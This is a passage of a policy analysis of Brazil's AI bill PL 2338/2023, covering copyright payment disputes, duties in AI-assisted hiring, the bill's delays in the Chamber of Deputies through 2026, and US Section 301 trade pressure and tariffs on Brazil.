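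Rights holders answered that disclosure is nothing new. Brazil's copyright law already requires anyone who reproduces a work to keep records that let the author check how the work earns money, according to slides on the Câmara dos Deputados website. EGEDA Brasil, which represents audiovisual producers, told the Câmara that tools for tracing works in training data and allocating payments already exist. The Culture Ministry's copyright secretary argued in a presentation to the Câmara that unclear rules would bring more lawsuits, and suggested a tax credit for AI companies that use protected content. In *Indicação nº 76/2026*, the lawyer Silvia Gandelman (2026) based the rights holders' claim on the Constitution and on treaties Brazil has joined.

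None of these replies answers the objection that a director of the Institute for Technology and Society, a Rio de Janeiro research centre, raised in a talk on 10 September 2025. According to the slides, posted on the Câmara dos Deputados website, a company can train its model in another country without paying Brazilian owners, and Brazil would then have no competitive models of its own. The text is open to this criticism because Article 65 ties payment to the use of works in training, not to the sale of the model in Brazil. A developer in São Paulo would clearly have to pay, but one in Texas could argue that the article does not apply to it. Congress could narrow the gap by making payment a condition of selling in Brazil, though the money would still have to be collected from companies abroad.

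### An American model in a Brazilian hiring process

If a Brazilian employer buys online access to a general-purpose model from a US firm and uses it to rank job applicants, that use is high-risk because Article 14 lists the screening and filtering of candidates. Using the model only to convert CVs to a common format would probably fall under the exception for narrow procedural tasks.

The employer is a deployer, but it may also be a developer, because it has arguably changed the system's purpose by turning a general model into a recruitment tool. The committee rejected amendments under which a change of purpose alone would not have made a company a developer, because a new purpose can by itself make a system riskier. The employer could reply that the US firm sells the model for any task, including hiring, so the purpose hasn't changed. Whoever counts as the developer of the recruitment tool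 must do the safety testing. If the US firm had sold a ready-made recruitment product, it would clearly be the developer.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | If the US firm has no office in Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI, explain the result, offer human review (Arts. 5–7) | Employer | Applicants | Enforceable against the employer |
| Keep records, test, check for bias (Art. 18) | Employer, for its own use of the model | Regulator and applicants | Enforceable against the employer |
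| Assess the impact on rights (Art. 25) | Whichever firm introduces the recruitment tool | Regulator and public | Enforceable if that firm is the employer |
| Give information and technical help (Arts. 18 and 32) | US firm | Employer | Mainly through the contract |
| Assess the model; if it poses systemic risk, document it and summarise its data (Arts. 29–30) | US firm | Regulator, users and public | Hard to enforce |
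| Disclose protected works and pay for them (Arts. 62 and 65) | US firm, if the articles cover training abroad | Owners of the works | Hard to enforce |

The ANPD would probably supervise the case because hiring has no sector regulator, although the financial authorities might supervise a bank's hiring. The ANPD could email the US firm and fine it, but if the firm had no assets in Brazil, the ANPD would need a foreign court's help to collect the fine.

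The ANPD's stronger option is to act through the customer by suspending the employer's use of the model, which would lose the US firm the sale. That works for one employer but is slow against a model with thousands of Brazilian customers. A local reseller would make the ANPD's job easier, because distributors must check that a high-risk system complies before they put it on the market. The Culture Ministry's secretary proposed going further by holding distributors responsible if a developer fails to disclose its training data.

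A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination would most likely sue the employer. Because the applicant cannot see how the model ranked the candidates, the judge could shift the burden of proof to the employer, which would then need information from the US firm to show that the ranking was lawful. A large bank could insist on a right to this information in its contract, but a small company that signs up online has to accept the firm's standard terms.

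## The bill in the Chamber of Deputies and US trade pressure, 2025 to 2026

The Senate's text reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. The Chamber assigned it to a special committee, a temporary body that examines one bill in place of several standing committees. Luísa Canziani chaired the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas party became rapporteur.

The special committee's work plan, *Plano de Trabalho* (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, 2025), scheduled ten public hearings between 10 June and 9 September. Two were on fundamental rights, two on generative AI and copyright, and one on the SIA, the proposed system of regulators. Three dealt with Brazil's AI industry, including its competitiveness, computing infrastructure and supervised test environments for new products. Seminars in Brazil's five regions and an international one were to follow, with the United States,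 the European Union and China among the possible guests. Ribeiro had until 25 November to write his report. The committee planned to vote by the end of December but missed that deadline.

### The government's companion bill

In December 2025 the government sent Congress its own bill to create the SIA, because under Brazil's constitution only the president can propose laws that create federal executive bodies or reorganise their duties. A senator proposed the earlier bill, PL 2338/2023. To avoid the constitutional problem, its Article 45 only authorises the government to set up the SIA, but other articles give new tasks to the ANPD and other regulators.

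If Congress passed those articles on its own initiative, a company facing a fine could ask a court to strike down the regulator's powers instead of disputing the breach. Foreign developers with large legal budgets would be well placed to try this. A bill from the president removes the defect, but it meant Ribeiro had to reconcile a second text with the Senate's at about the time his own report was due.

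### The postponements of 2026

By June 2026 a vote seemed close. *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI among the main items before Congress in the week beginning 7 June. Two days later the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. According to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026), Ribeiro had not finished his report and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Motta also mentioned a blocked agenda, which usually means that the Chamber has missed the 45-day deadline for an urgent bill from the president and must deal with that bill before most other votes.

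Motta had good reason to consult the Senate, which would have the final say on any changes. Without a prior agreement, deputies could spend months on amendments that the Senate later removed.

In mid-July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Meanwhile, companies had to comply with the Superior Electoral Court's requirements for the 2026 campaign, which Startupi described as immediate and severe.

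The elections passed without a vote on the bill. On 3 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting to clear pending business and pass the 2027 budget (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). By 5 December there was apparently still no date for the AI bill, and Ribeiro does not appear to have published a draft, so it is unclear what he would change in the Senate's text. The chapter on regulators will probably change, because the companion bill covers the same subject. The copyright provisions may also change, since rights holders and AI companies still disagreed widely at the hearings.

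The deputies' term ends on 31 January 2027, and the special committee ends with it. The bill will not lapse, because it came from the Senate. If the Chamber has not voted by then, the new deputies will have to decide how to examine the bill, possibly with a different rapporteur.

### What US companies asked Washington to do

While the committee was holding its hearings, the bill became a subject of US trade policy. On 15 July 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of US trade law, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. The investigation covered six subjects: digital trade and electronic payments, preferential tariffs, anti-corruption enforcement, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. Jamieson Greer, the Trade Representative, presented it mainly as an answer to Brazil's "attacks on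 American social media companies".

The most detailed US objection to the AI bill came from the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), an association of American companies that trade and invest abroad. NFTC's *Written Submission of the National Foreign Trade Council* (2025), filed on 18 August, names Bill 2338/2023 and argues that several of its provisions are unreasonable and would burden US commerce. Its complaints vary in strength:

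- The NFTC thought the bill took a "blanket approach" that would catch everyday business functions as well as high-risk uses. This is partly right, because a few duties apply to every AI system, though the heaviest do not.
- It complained that the bill did not clearly separate the developer of a high-risk system from the company that deploys it. The Senate's text does separate them, though the line blurs when a customer adapts a model.
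- It described the copyright payments as "extraterritorial taxes" on AI developers. The money would go to copyright owners, not the state.

The last complaint is the opposite of the Brazilian objection that foreign firms would avoid the payments by training elsewhere. The Senate's text does not settle which is right, and one side will object more strongly whichever way the Chamber decides.

The NFTC also objected to other Brazilian digital policies, including a planned competition law, possible charges on content companies for using telecoms networks, new requirements for data centres and proposals for digital taxes. It argued that such measures would hurt American companies while sparing Chinese competitors. But it did not want the US tariffs then in force. In August 2025 President Trump had added 40 percentage points to an existing 10% tariff on imports from Brazil. The NFTC warned that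 this would disrupt US supply chains and invite retaliation, and it asked the US government to offer tariff relief in exchange for changes in Brazilian policy.

Other US groups wanted different things from Brazil. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, which represents American copyright industries, asked that Brazil's AI proposals meet the intellectual property standards of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process (IIPA, 2026). Film studios and record companies could welcome disclosure of training data that AI developers would rather keep secret. They would gain less from the right to payment, because the Senate's text sets conditions for foreign copyright owners.

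Ashley Baker, director of the Committee for Justice, a US advocacy group, attacked the AI bill more harshly in an April 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Brazil’s digital power grab punishes America and helps China*. Baker contends that the bill would impose some of the world's most restrictive rules on American companies and had already frozen large-scale AI investment in Brazil, but gives no figures for the freeze. In the same article, Baker reports that ByteDance was preparing investments that would make Brazil a "pillar" of its operations in the Western Hemisphere.

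### The findings and the tariff

Greer cited decades of USTR's National Trade Estimate, an annual report on foreign trade barriers, when he opened the investigation. The 2026 edition, published on 31 March, has eight pages on Brazil. According to The Rio Times' *White House Targets Brazil Over Pix, Blusinhas Tax and Social Media* (2026), the report's complaints included import taxes on small parcels, social media regulation, the competition bill and Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a trade body for technology firms, welcomed the report's attention to digital barriers worldwide and listed the main ones, including digital taxes, platform regulation and limits on cloud services. Neither summary mentions the AI bill or AI laws in general, although the full report may do so in passing.

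To act under Section 301, USTR must find that a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens or restricts US commerce. On 1 June 2026, USTR determined that Brazilian practices in all six areas met this test. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026) reports that interested parties submitted more than 295 comments and rebuttals and that the two governments consulted on 15 and 16 April.

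On 15 July USTR imposed a 25% tariff on most imports from Brazil, with exemptions for beef, orange juice, aircraft and energy products, among others. The tariff took effect a week later and was the first major one on a single country under Section 301 since Trump's emergency tariffs ended in February, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026).

USTR made two complaints about digital policy in the fact sheet it issued with the tariff. It said Brazilian courts had secretly ordered X, Meta and Google to remove political content and suspend the accounts of US residents, and had punished companies that refused. It also said Brazil had favoured Pix over American payment services. The fact sheet does not mention the AI bill or the ANPD's orders to Meta and X over AI.

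Twenty members of the US House of Representatives then asked Greer to raise the competition bill in any trade talks with Brazil, in a letter of 23 July published by the Office of Rep. Adrian Smith (2026). They called the bill a copy of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms. They did not mention the AI bill.

| US document | Does it name the AI bill? | Main digital complaints |
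|---|---|---|
| NFTC filing, August 2025 | Yes, with specific objections | AI bill, competition law, network charges, data centres, digital taxes, Pix |
| IIPA filing, 2026 | It asks for standards in AI proposals generally | Copyright protection and online piracy |
| National Trade Estimate, March 2026 | Not in the summaries by The Rio Times and CCIA | Pix, competition bill, social media rules |
| USTR fact sheet, July 2026 | No | Court orders to platforms, Pix |
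| Letter from the Office of Rep. Adrian Smith, July 2026 | No | Competition bill |

### Brazil's reply

In August 2025 Brazil sent USTR a 91-page response rejecting the investigation as an illegitimate use of unilateral US trade law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brazil Pushes Back Against US Probe Into Its Trade Practices* (2025). Brazil replied again on 1 July 2026, after the findings but before the tariff.

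Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) argues on legal grounds that USTR described policies it disliked without showing how they harmed US commerce, and that the United States should take disputes covered by World Trade Organization rules to that organisation. On the facts, Brazil says that its law treats domestic and foreign platforms alike, and that US companies feature in the best-known disputes because they are the largest in the market. It adds that Google Pay had been the largest payment initiator on Pix, and that the United States had sold more goods to Brazil than it bought in every year since 2008.

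Brazil's government did not need to defend the AI bill, because USTR had made no finding about it. The government also pointed to a footnote in which USTR declined, "at this time", to make findings on two other parts of Brazilian law that matter to AI companies. These were the restrictions on sending personal data abroad and the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on platforms' liability, which the Brazilian authorities had used in their case against X over Grok. USTR kept open the option of returning to both.

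Brazil's main defence of the AI bill would probably also be that it treats foreign and domestic firms equally. But in practice, the duties on developers of the most capable models would fall almost entirely on foreign firms. Brazil would attribute this to who sells AI there, while the NFTC regards the disproportionate effect as a burden in itself. Section 301 gives USTR an advantage in this argument because it allows USTR to act against a practice it finds "unreasonable" even if the practice is not discriminatory.

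### The competition bill

The government sent its competition bill for digital markets, PL 4675/2025, to Congress in September 2025, about six months after the AI bill had reached the Chamber. In March 2026 deputies approved an urgency procedure that let the bill skip committee review. *Sem consenso, votação do PL das big techs é adiada na Câmara* (Oliveira and Feitosa, 2026) reports that Motta postponed the vote on 17 November because the rapporteur was negotiating for the support of party groups. The Chamber passed the bill on 3 December and sent it to the Senate.

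According to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, the bill would create a department in CADE, the competition authority, to investigate large digital companies. A group would come under scrutiny if its gross annual revenue reached R$50 billion worldwide, about US$9 billion, or R$5 billion in Brazil. The department would also have to examine factors such as the group's market power, its control of data and how far other businesses depend on it. CADE's tribunal could then declare the group systemically relevant and impose special obligations on it.

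Nearly all the largest American technology companies could qualify, including Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft. So could ByteDance, whose worldwide revenue is far above the threshold, which weakens the NFTC's claim that the law would spare Chinese companies. In the government's original version, fines could reach 20% of a company's global turnover, according to The Rio Times. The AI bill caps fines at R$50 million per infraction, so the competition bill could cost a large US company much more.

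In Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, Motta celebrated the vote, argued that a fast-changing market needed clear rules, and stressed that the text prohibits any interference with content moderation or free expression. This prohibition addresses a fear that had also troubled the Senate's debate on AI, and it may have reassured Brazilian deputies as well as Washington.

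### Did US pressure delay the AI bill?

The timing gives some support to the idea that US trade pressure contributed to the delay. Motta put off the AI vote eight days after USTR announced its findings, and one day after the tariff, Startupi reported that the vote had been delayed until after the elections. Brazil's government was negotiating over tariffs, so it also had a reason to avoid giving Washington a new grievance, though neither it nor Motta was likely to admit this in public.

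But the findings did not keep the bill off the Chamber's agenda, where it was listed on 7 June, nearly a week later. The committee had also continued its hearings after the investigation opened in July 2025. An unfinished report, the need to reconcile a second bill, the Senate's final say and the approaching election are enough to explain the delays.

The competition bill is the better test of US pressure, because US officials and legislators had singled it out and the Chamber passed it anyway. But unlike the AI bill, it was the government's own, had an urgency procedure, and had a finished text from its rapporteur. The tariff was also already in force by the time of the vote, so the threat of imposing it was weaker. The comparison suggests that US pressure alone probably could not have stopped the AI bill, but the pressure may still have made deputies less eager to finish it.

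American companies can also try to influence the bill more directly by lobbying in Brazil, where the Senate made large concessions to business before any Section 301 case existed. If their objections affect the Chamber's version, the evidence is most likely to appear in Ribeiro's text, for example as a narrower duty to pay for training data.
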